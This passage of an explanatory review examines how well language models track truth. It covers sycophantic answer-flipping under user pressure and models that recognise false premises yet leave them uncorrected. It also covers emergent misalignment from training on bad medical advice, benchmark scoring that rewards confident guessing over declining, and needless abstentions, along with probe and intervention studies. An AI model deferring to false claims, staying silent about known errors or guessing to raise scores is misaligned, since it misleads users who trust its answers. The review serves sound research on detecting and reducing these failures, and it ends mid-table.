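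Hua and colleagues therefore make a good case that researchers have exaggerated how much scores depend on wording, but their results do not show that a user can reword a question without risk. *Say It Another Way*, a 2025 study of controlled paraphrases, found that some types of paraphrase changed accuracy substantially even where the average over all types looked stable.

### Does tuning make a model less sensitive to wording?

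Comparisons of base and tuned models have produced conflicting results. Zhou and colleagues found that tuned models were more stable across natural rewordings. But in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), ordinary instruction tuning often made models more sensitive to prompt changes than their base versions, and Llama-3-8B became more sensitive with every training dataset. That paper's sensitivity index covers spelling errors and format changes as well as rewordings, so the two studies did not test quite the same thing.

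The same experiment suggests that the weighting of the training loss matters. The researchers varied how much the tokens of the prompt and of the reply counted. Giving less weight to the reply consistently reduced sensitivity, while the usual loss gave the most stable model in only one of 15 combinations. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* concludes from other studies that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity in place.

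Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) notes that most studies compare different released models. It instead tests one model before and after SFT on a particular task, using a fixed set of paraphrased instructions.

Rigid scoring could also favour tuned models in these comparisons. A base model's replies vary more in form, so a rule written for one form will probably score more of them wrongly and make the base model look less stable. Hua and colleagues tested only tuned models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

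### Asking whether a claim is true

Questions such as "Is this claim true?" may introduce another bias, a tendency to say yes whatever the claim. Psychologists call this truth bias when people show it in judging whether others are honest. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models make 4,800 such judgments under several prompts. Reasoning models had less truth bias than the other models but still more than people typically do. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives what appear to be this study's averages, 59.3% for reasoning models and 71.0% for the others, and adds that the gap was inconsistent across models.

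Three advanced models, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1, did well on true statements and poorly on deceptive ones. Barkett and colleagues call this a sycophantic tendency, but a general habit of answering "true" would produce the same pattern without deference to the user. A model that randomly answers "true" 80% of the time gets 80% of the true statements right and 20% of the false ones.

Context can make models more or less likely to call a message truthful. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave models theories of how people lie. A theory that people assume honesty by default generally made the models call more messages truthful, whether or not they were. Another theory, based on looking for verifiable details, made them call fewer messages truthful on four of five datasets.

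To separate bias from truth tracking, a researcher has to compare how often a model accepts true claims with how often it accepts false ones. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true claims accepted + share of false claims rejected)

A model's score equals 50% plus half the difference between its acceptance rates for true and false claims. A model that accepts both at the same rate scores 50%, whatever that rate is.

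### How fine-tuning changed the acceptance of claims

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, measured these rates before and after further training. They wanted models that are susceptible to misleading presentation so that they could simulate how misinformation spreads. They started with 191,817 claims that human annotators had checked against Wikipedia. They then used a language model to reword each claim in five styles: authoritative, consensus, emotional, sensationalist and prestige. The authoritative version, for example, attributes the claim to "a widely recognized authority". A second model checked that the main assertion had not changed.

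The researchers then trained instruction-tuned models to label claims as supported or refuted, using only correct labels. Each model's balanced accuracy and its rate of rejecting false claims let us calculate how often it accepted true ones.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.7% | 20.5% | 8.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.0% | 55.8% | 17.2 points |
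| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 10.8 points |
| The same Llama-3.1-8B after 200,000 training examples | 91.5% | 78.7% | 12.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 92.7% | 80.9% | 11.8 points |
| The same Mistral-7B after 200,000 training examples | 60.3% | 41.9% | 18.4 points |

Before training, Mistral accepted most claims and Qwen rejected most, but they distinguished true claims from false ones about equally well. The same training then made Llama accept more claims and Mistral accept fewer. Llama's ability to tell true claims from false ones barely changed, and Mistral's improved somewhat. Fine-tuning on correct labels can therefore change how often a model accepts claims far more than how well it tells true from false. The test used only 999 claims, and all the models were fairly close to guessing, so small differences in the last column mean little.

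De Lima and colleagues also report the average probability of accepting a false claim, which fell to 1.1% in the fully trained Mistral, even though that model still accepted 42% of the false claims. The model likely assigned most of the probability to text other than the two labels, so the rates in the table are more reliable.

In the next experiment, the researchers reduced the penalty for accepting false claims in one style to 30% of its normal weight. In Llama, training aimed at the authoritative style raised the probability of accepting false claims by 5.3 points in that style and by 4.7 to 5.6 points in every other style. Training aimed at the sensationalist style raised it by 3.1 to 3.5 points in all styles. These figures fit a general increase in credulity better than the researchers' description of localized changes with some spillover to other styles.

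The researchers then tested how small changes add up when a model's judgments affect what it sees next. In each run, a model judged 100 claims, one at a time and without memory of the earlier ones. When the model accepted a claim, the program chose the next one from the five most similar unseen claims. If the accepted claim was false, the program chose only from other false claims. When the model rejected a claim, the program chose the next one at random. In a comparison test, the program chose every claim at random.

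The score for a run is the sum of the log probabilities the model gave to the correct labels, so scores closer to zero are better. With feedback, the model trained to be less careful about authoritative claims scored −147.9, about 19 points worse than the −128.8 scored by a model trained with the normal penalty. Without feedback, the scores were −115.1 and −110.6, a gap of less than 5 points.

De Lima and colleagues interpret this as evidence that localized shifts compound under feedback. However, the selection rule makes this result likely even if the shifts were not localized, because a model that accepts more false claims is then shown more of them, and it does worst on those. The experiment still shows how a small bias can matter more in use than in a test with random questions. But recommendation systems do not normally follow an accepted falsehood with only more falsehoods, so the size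 of the effect is specific to this simulation.

### How a user states a claim

In the experiment described earlier, which measured rates of sycophancy and correction separately, Seo and colleagues also tested 21 ways of stating a user's opinion. The wordings varied along eight dimensions, such as the user's confidence and expertise, the source of the claim, and the importance of the task.

Users' opinions swayed models most when they were stated confidently, attributed to an outside source or presented as shared. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong, average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, to 28%. The next largest drop, 16 points, came from attributing a claim to an unnamed expert. Opinions worded with "I am not very sure" swayed models least, whether they were right or wrong. Claims attributed to ChatGPT also had less effect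 than those from a person or an article.

The result for "we" needs caution because, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge, this wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario. The user says that "we" think X and then asks what "we" think, so a model that repeats X has arguably answered the question. Models also accepted valid corrections most often with this wording, as would be expected if they simply repeated the stated answer.

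Other details had little effect. An opinion changed accuracy whether or not the user claimed expertise, promised to evaluate the reply or asked the model not to disappoint them. Changing the wording within each of these dimensions changed average accuracy by at most 2 points. The importance of the task and whether the user had already submitted an answer changed it by at most 4 points.

This partly conflicts with earlier research on authority. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), for instance, found more sycophancy when the prompt invoked an authority than when it gave the user's own view. Seo and colleagues also found that outside experts were persuasive, but a user's claim to be an expert, which a model has no way to check, had little effect in their test.

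A model can also be easily swayed by a user's opinion without being sensitive to how the opinion is worded. Qwen models had the largest gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect user opinions, but the exact wording had relatively little effect. A test that only compared wordings would make them look stable, even though their answers depended heavily on the user's opinion.

Models also abandoned correct answers more often on questions about people, the arts and sports (24 to 26% of the time) than on questions about geography, history and science (13 to 16%). The difference remained among questions of similar difficulty. Models' knowledge of particular people and works may be less robust.

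Some of the measured flips were probably not factual errors. One of the questions on which models flipped most often was what sort of creature a water moccasin is. They switched to the suggested "incorrect" answer 84% of the time. For questions like this, the suggestion was sometimes a broader or narrower category, such as "reptile" instead of "snake". Seo and colleagues scored answers by matching text, so a true reply could count as wrong.

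Larger models resisted false opinions better but did not consistently recover better from their own errors. Across topics and models, a wrong first answer became right about 10% of the time when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 53% of the time when the user suggested the right one.

### Who gave the answer?

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented the same answer either in the user's message or as the model's own reply, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They tested tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on four-option MMLU questions.

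All six models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points. The effect also appeared on math problems, questions about misconceptions, and open-ended questions.

For each question, the researchers placed all four options in the model's turn, one after another, whether or not the model had chosen them. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. The totals were 198 to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135 to 243% when they came from the user. A model therefore seems to treat an answer's appearance in its own turn as evidence that the answer is right, even when someone else put it there.

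This is compatible with the finding that models adopt users' answers. A user's suggestion can change which answer a model gives, while text in the model's own turn can make it more confident in an answer already in the context.

As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, though anything that lowers an overconfident model's estimates would produce part of that improvement. The change was especially useful for some wrong answers, for which the model's confidence was as high as 60% when the answer appeared in its own turn but close to zero when it appeared in a user message.

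The study also compared base and tuned versions, but in a different test that measured confidence as the probability of each answer letter. Tuning alone raised average calibration error by 13 points and accuracy by about 4. Adding the chat template raised calibration error by nearly 3 more points and accuracy by about 1 more. The main test of ownership had no base models, so it does not show that tuning created the preference for the model's own answers.

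### The system prompt

Developers' instructions to put accuracy first have a strong effect on models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages, adapting to the model's replies. In 390 scenarios, it tested sycophancy, which included undeserved praise or blame as well as agreement with false claims. Another 110 tested whether the model acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances, represented it accurately and respected their choices. A language model graded the conversations.

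With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models failed between 26% and 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. With a prompt that told them to prioritize accuracy, all eight improved by 24 to 57 percentage points. The most common failure under the ordinary prompt, giving up a supported position under pressure without new evidence, fell from 33% of scenarios to 5%.

The same prompt made every model colder or more dismissive, and the change was statistically significant in five. The rate at which GPT-5.6-Sol failed to acknowledge the user rose from 0.9% to 25.5%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate rose from 1.8% to 12.8%, and Grok 4.6's from 26.4% to 40.0%. About half of these failures were severe. The researchers call this the paternalism trap, in which a model sticks to the facts but ignores or overrides the person. Ibrahim and colleagues had found the reverse problem, that training models to be warm made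 them less accurate.

The trade-off can change. The researchers also wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four models. The table shows two of them.

| Model and measure | Ordinary prompt | Prompt for accuracy and warmth | Prompt for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 24.9% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, coldness | 5.5% | under 2% | 41.8% |
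| GPT-6-Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6-Astra, coldness | 0.9% | under 1% | 15.5% |

Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere. Their results also depend on a single automated judge, which agreed moderately well with human graders on a held-out set. They found more coldness when they used a stronger simulated user.

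The main finding for truth tracking is that a few instructions substantially changed the conclusions that the same models gave to users. Their weights had not changed, so the models must already have been able to hold those positions. The researchers found no sign that the accuracy prompt also made the models stubborn. Under either main prompt, no model refused to revise its view when the evidence required it. But since no model failed that part of the test, it may have been too easy to reveal a small increase in stubbornness.

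### Why a stable answer can be wrong

A model can give the same false answer however a user words the question. Suppose a researcher asks for the capital of Australia in ten different ways:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Canberra every time. The wording does not affect a correct answer. | Sydney every time. The model has a fixed misconception. |
| Unstable | Canberra in most wordings and Sydney in the rest. The model has useful information but does not always use it. | Sydney, Melbourne and Perth in different wordings. The model is probably guessing. |

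Tracking truth requires stable and correct answers, but one such answer is not enough to show that a model does it. A model that calls every claim true will be stable and correct on every true claim. Researchers have to test it on false claims too to see that its answers do not depend on the facts.

Many stability measures do not distinguish consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones, the two cells in the top row. The questions on which Hua and colleagues' annotators found the same result in all 12 templates included some that the model got wrong every time. A reward for consistency alone would have the same weakness, since a model could earn it by giving the same wrong answer, such as Sydney, every time.

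An unstable model can even be easier to improve than a stable one. Suppose two models each answer 100 true/false questions in many wordings, and both are right 60% of the time. Model A is always right on 60 questions and always wrong on the other 40. Model B has an independent 60% chance of being right each time it answers, whatever the question or wording. If a user asks each question in five wordings and takes the majority answer, model A still gets 60% right, but model B gets about 68% right. With 25 wordings, model B reaches about 85%. Real errors are rarely independent, so the gain would usually be smaller. But when model B's answers differ between wordings, the user still has a reason to check them.

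## Measurements inside the model: what it represents and what it says

A false answer does not reveal what a model represents internally. Two models may both say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, one because nothing in it favours Canberra, and the other because a user's remark outweighed whatever in it favoured Canberra. Fine-tuning could change what a model represents as true, or only what it says. In open-weight models, researchers can look for the difference in the hidden states that each layer produces.

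### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. To build one for truth, they give the model many true and false statements and record the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token. One simple method then subtracts the averages:

t = average h for true statements − average h for false statements

The result, t, is a direction in the space of hidden states. For a new statement, the researchers multiply each number in h by the matching number in t and add up the products. A higher total means the statement looks more like the true ones.

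A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information that separates the two groups, but not that the model uses it. The probe can pick up anything that differs between the groups, such as how familiar the statements are. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers need an intervention, in which they change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes. They may add a multiple of t or replace a hidden state with one recorded from another prompt (patching). Gupta and colleagues used both a probe and an intervention in their work on misleading cues.

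The two methods can give different results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a general direction that separated true from false across all their datasets, and others that worked for only one kind of statement. They then shifted the activations of a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each direction while it answered 1,024 factual questions. The general direction, which was the best for detecting falsehoods, lowered the truth margin by an average of 0.07, while the specialized directions raised it by an average of 0.05. Both effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 improves the odds of the right answer by about 5%.

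### The truth direction before and after tuning

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with an SFT version and Meta's final tuned version. Each prompt gave four solved examples and then a simple statement, such as "The city of New York is in the United States", for the model to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". The researchers trained probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. They also applied the base model's probe to the hidden states of the tuned models. The table gives the share of statements that each probe classified correctly.

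| Test statements | Base model, own probe | SFT model, own probe | SFT model, base probe | Final model, own probe | Final model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
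| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 94.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe worked about as well on the tuned models as their own probes did. Its average accuracy was 89.5% on the base model and 93.2% on the final model, but two-thirds of that gain came from the statements about cities. Adding the base model's truth direction to a tuned model's hidden states changed its TRUE/FALSE answers about as effectively as adding the tuned model's own direction. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning largely preserves the internal representation of truth, and they report the same for Mistral models.

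The researchers also used patching to find where the models store facts. The important layers and tokens were almost the same before and after tuning. Hidden states from the base model nearly always worked when patched into a tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Tuning therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts and add some new ones.

The evidence is strongest for short, clear statements that the model has to judge. The researchers read the hidden state just before the model wrote "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the direction may partly represent the word the model is about to write. Adding the direction to the hidden state would then change the answer even if the direction had little to do with truth in ordinary replies.

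The base model's direction for refusing harmful requests carried over less well to the final Llama model, which refused 98% of such requests. Removing the final model's own refusal direction from its hidden states lowered that rate to 1%, while removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. Refusing a harmful request differs from saying "I don't know", so this result doesn't show whether abstention has an internal basis in the base model.

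Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons cause tuned models' overconfidence. These are units in the last layer that make all the output probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. But they compared the neurons' weights, not how strongly the neurons respond to a prompt, so tuned models might still use them differently.

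### How tuning affects the signal for sycophantic answers

Ying and colleagues found a clearer change when models gave in to users. The researchers asked models science and math questions, then repeated the questions with a message from a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If a model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. They then tested whether probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as definitions and empirical facts, could detect these lies.

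The probes had a ROC AUC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the tuned version. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ROC AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.59 after tuning. Tuning can therefore preserve the truth direction for plain facts while making it less useful for detecting answers given under pressure.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation helps explain why tuned models are more sycophantic, but the experiment does not establish that it causes sycophancy. Some of the switches may not have been lies. A model may treat an expert's answer as evidence, as Bayes' rule sometimes requires, and come to represent the new answer as more likely, in which case a truth probe would be right not to flag it. Probes trained on the sycophantic examples themselves detected them almost perfectly, so the hidden states contain something distinctive about these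 cases, though it may not be falsehood.

### False premises that models leave uncorrected

Ordinary tasks can also keep a model from using what it knows. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026; not the Chen who led the work on pinpoint tuning) wrote 300 requests with false premises. One asked for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize speech on relativity, though he won the prize mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect. They gave models each request alone and then within a longer task that assigned the user a role, required a format and discouraged unrequested comments.

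All eight models corrected most of the premises when the request stood alone, but far fewer within a task. GPT-5.1's correction rate fell from 96% to 10%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 99% to 68%. Qwen3.5-Plus did best, with a drop from 99% to 80%. The researchers tried up to ten versions of the task for each premise and seem to have counted a premise as uncorrected if the model complied with any of them. The failure rate for a single prompt may therefore be lower. Some of the silence is also understandable because the models were told not to comment, but a user who believes the premise would still be misled.

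Chen and colleagues argue that the models register the error in both conditions. In Qwen3.5-9B, the hidden states at the false claim were nearly identical with and without the task, and the model assigned low probability to the same claims. But any sentence might produce similar hidden states in two contexts, and unusual names get low probability whether or not the claim is true. Comparing the false claims with true versions would have been more informative. The model also corrected the same premises when asked directly, which is better evidence that it had the knowledge.

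The intervention gives further support. Qwen3.5-9B had corrected 134 premises only when the request stood alone, so the researchers had both a correcting and a complying response for each. They averaged the difference between hidden states in such pairs and added the resulting direction at a middle layer. This raised the correction rate within tasks from 0% to 58%. In a separate comparison, the correction rate was 50% with the learned direction and 10% with a random one.

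Telling the model to check the facts raised the correction rate to 21% without changing the hidden states. The stronger intervention lowered Qwen's score on a difficult knowledge test from 78% to 61%, though Llama 3.1 8B's score rose. The main results cover no true premises, so we can't tell how often the intervention would make a model "correct" a true statement.

### What decides between answering and abstaining

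Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied models that answer questions they should decline. They used ten instruction-tuned models and three sets of questions, some of them unanswerable. Before each reply began, they compared the model's scores for possible first tokens:

commit–abstain margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an abstention

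A positive margin favours answering, and its sign matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower on unanswerable questions, but it was still positive on about 30% of them.

The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and its MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately). To find the important parts, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate. They trained the gates twice to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, once with pressure to open and once with pressure to close. The parts whose gates resisted the pressure made up the "circuit", typically about 5% of all parts.

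The parts that push the model toward answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that push it toward abstaining in later ones. As a hypothetical example, if the early parts added 6 to the margin in favour of answering and the later parts subtracted 4, the margin would still be 2, so the model would answer despite an internal signal against it.

Interventions partly supported this account. When the researchers amplified the parts that promote abstaining, the models answered 20% of unanswerable questions instead of 30%, but declined 42% of answerable ones instead of 32%. Amplifying the parts that promote answering had the reverse effect. Each intervention mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, as changing the threshold for answering would.

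With the parts that supposedly favour answering removed, the models mostly switched from abstaining to answering, when they would be expected to abstain more. They also became much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so these parts help the model make that distinction as well as pushing it to answer.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's parts. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins, and reduced needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. A classifier using the same number of parts from outside the circuit did no better than the margins. The circuit therefore contains useful information that the model partly loses when it adds up the contributions. Abstention training might teach a model to use this information, but the researchers did not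 test that.

The experiment covers only questions that nobody can answer from the information given, and leaves out answerable questions that the model gets wrong. It also includes no base models, so it doesn't show whether pretraining or tuning produced the circuit.

### Playing a role and changing a representation

A model can also say false things because it is playing someone who believed them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses 15 historical characters, including Darwin. It compares false statements that a character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible ether, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

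The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a character in several ways. Prompts and SFT on 300 replies in character made it play the role convincingly. Open Character Training went further, using DPO and SFT on the model's descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, they trained another copy on bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, where a model behaves harmfully well beyond the subject of its training.

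Researchers measured change inside the model on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. To test the model's behaviour, they put a false claim in its own turn, then replied that many experts disagreed. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training | Rise in the internal truth score of false statements | False claims defended | False claims used in later reasoning |
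|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Supervised fine-tuning on a character changed what the model said much more than it changed the model's internal signal. The signal scored the character's false beliefs slightly higher than other false statements but well below true ones, and the model usually withdrew these beliefs when challenged. Training on bad advice changed both the signal and the behaviour. The model defended false claims more often than true ones (56% against 35%), although only 6% of its replies to open questions counted as misaligned.

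The comparison is not exact because the test statements differed. For the model trained on bad advice, the table gives the internal rise for statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities, but the behavioural tests also covered other subjects. A rise of 0.28 is only about a quarter of the distance between the average false and true statements, so the training moved the representation of these falsehoods only part of the way towards that of true statements. The model with Open Character Training defended its claims just as often with a much smaller internal change, so behaviour alone does not show how far the representation has moved.

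### Objections to truth probes

Probes often fail on new kinds of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), cited by Ying and colleagues, found that probes trained on positive statements failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". Azizian and colleagues (2025) found that truth directions from different tasks were nearly at right angles, which suggests that models have no single representation of truth.

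Defenders reply that the training data was too narrow. Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the failure on negation by using two directions instead of one, and Liu and colleagues (2024) improved transfer by training on more than 40 datasets. Ying and colleagues add that ordinary measures of angle mislead because most dimensions of the hidden states barely vary. When they gave more weight to the dimensions that do vary, the similarity between two directions predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer. Their measure makes failures easier to predict, but a probe trained on many kinds of falsehood can still miss a new one.

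A probe may also track how plausible a statement is. Sturgeon and colleagues reply that the direction separating what a character would believe from what it would reject was almost at right angles to their truth direction. But if they used the ordinary measure of angle, Ying and colleagues' criticism applies to this reply too. Sturgeon and colleagues' better evidence is that a statement's internal score helped predict whether the model would defend it, although the correlation was weak.

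A conversation can also change how a model represents truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used yes/no questions to find a truth direction in Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so that the direction would not just reflect instructions. They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant made mystical claims about chakras and called itself a god. Afterwards, the internal signal for questions about chakras reversed, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 78% to 0%. The signal for general science questions stayed about the same.

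When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the signal switched back and forth with the role. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the changes as role-play rather than lasting changes in belief. The switching is hard to reconcile with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that prompts barely moved the signal. But the experiments used different models and questions, and a long conversation may affect the signal more than a short description of a character. Either way, a high score from a truth probe may only mean that a statement fits the current conversation.

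### Three internal sources of a false answer

Counting a model's wrong answers does not show whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge, has it but does not use it, or whether its internal representation has changed. Each measurement has weaknesses, so researchers need several to distinguish these explanations.

| Source of the false answer | Evidence for it | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The right answer does not appear in any wording or in many samples, and probes find no reliable signal for it | Give the model a document or search tool, or train it to decline |
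| Unused knowledge | The model answers correctly in a plainer prompt, or an intervention brings back the right answer | Change the instructions, train the model under pressure, or use the internal signal to choose the reply |
| Changed representation | Training raises the internal truth score of the false claim, and the model defends the claim and reasons from it | Correct the training that caused the change, then repeat the internal and behavioural tests |

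Training a model to decline can make matters worse by wasting knowledge that a better prompt would have brought out. Instructing the model to be honest may recover unused knowledge, but it is less likely to help if the representation itself has changed, because the false answer then agrees more closely with the model's internal signal. A lie detector based on that signal could miss the error for the same reason.

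The sources of failure can also overlap. A model may prefer the right answer only weakly and abandon it when a user suggests another, so both more knowledge and more resistance to suggestion would help. If a conversation has changed the signal only temporarily, starting a new conversation may restore it. Outside researchers cannot read the hidden states of closed models. They can still ask the question alone, reword it and challenge the answer, but these tests are better at distinguishing unused knowledge from missing knowledge than at detecting a changed representation.

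## Benchmark analysis: what rankings hide and what a failure profile shows

Someone choosing a model usually sees its place on a leaderboard, not its individual answers or its hidden states. Leaderboards mostly rank models by accuracy, which hides much of what matters for truth tracking. Suppose two models each face the same 1,000 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right when it answers | Score if an error costs 1 point |
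|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 480 | 20 | 50% | 51% | 20 |
| B | 480 | 170 | 350 | 48% | 74% | 310 |

Accuracy ranks model A first, with 20 more right answers than B. But A also has 310 more wrong answers, so it keeps its lead only if the penalty for each error is less than about 0.06 of a point. With a one-point penalty, B scores far higher. With a three-point penalty, A scores −940 and B −30, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would score higher than both.

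A's higher accuracy does not show that it has more knowledge. If B guessed on the 350 questions it declined, it would overtake A by getting only 21 of them (6%) right. B could even be A with a filter that removes 330 answers, 310 of them wrong.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs k points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

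p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than declining, when

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so a model raises its expected score even by giving an answer with a 1% chance of being right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to explain why false statements survive further training. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks set the penalty for wrong answers at zero. The paper's 2025 preprint examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair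 reply that contains a falsehood.

Outsiders cannot repeat a company's model development with a different leaderboard, so the claim about released models rests mainly on argument. The TruthRL experiment supports the mechanism, since Llama stopped declining questions altogether when training penalized "I don't know" as much as an error. But the experiment changed the training reward directly, while a leaderboard influences training only through developers' decisions.

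Kalai and colleagues want to keep the existing benchmarks and state the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. The rule might deduct 3 points for a wrong answer or, equivalently, give "I don't know" 75% of the credit for a right answer. Some human exams already work this way. India's engineering entrance exam deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know the rule before they start.

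### SimpleQA: similar accuracy, three times the errors

OpenAI's SimpleQA results resemble the hypothetical example. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues used them to compare a small GPT-5 model with an older model, o4-mini.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answers | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
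| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

The older model has slightly higher accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. It scores higher overall only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.04 of a point. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5-thinking-mini still answers too often, because fewer than half of its answers are right.

Declining more questions does not by itself explain GPT-5-thinking-mini's results. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it answered only 48% of them, it would have got about 12% right, not the 22% that GPT-5-thinking-mini got right. The newer model must therefore be better at declining questions it would get wrong, or able to answer more questions correctly. The figures don't show which, and the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any single part of their training.

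The misleading ranking comes from quoting only SimpleQA's accuracy, since the benchmark also counts unattempted questions separately. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as answering as many questions as possible correctly while keeping errors to a minimum. It also reports that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. In AbstentionBench, reasoning training made models decline less often, but its questions are unanswerable, while SimpleQA's are difficult mostly because they ask about obscure facts.

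In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring models by accuracy discourages developers from using a simple filter. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the filter, a model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined otherwise. The filter reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions included a stated reward for declining, the scores gave developers a reason to adopt the filter. The filter selected among existing answers, as in Terven and colleagues' work, and did not change the models.

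### How AA-Omniscience reorders the models

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, has expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. According to Artificial Analysis, a score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. The score is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the same rule that gave model B its 310 points.

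When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the rankings already depended on the measure. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while three Claude models had the lowest "hallucination rates". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's general index but poorly on this benchmark because they so often answered wrongly instead of declining.

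In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first on accuracy but third on the index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. In early September, Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43, although Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. Where both accuracy and the index are available, subtraction gives the approximate share of wrong answers:

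| Model | Right | Index | Wrong | Neither right nor wrong | Hallucination rate |
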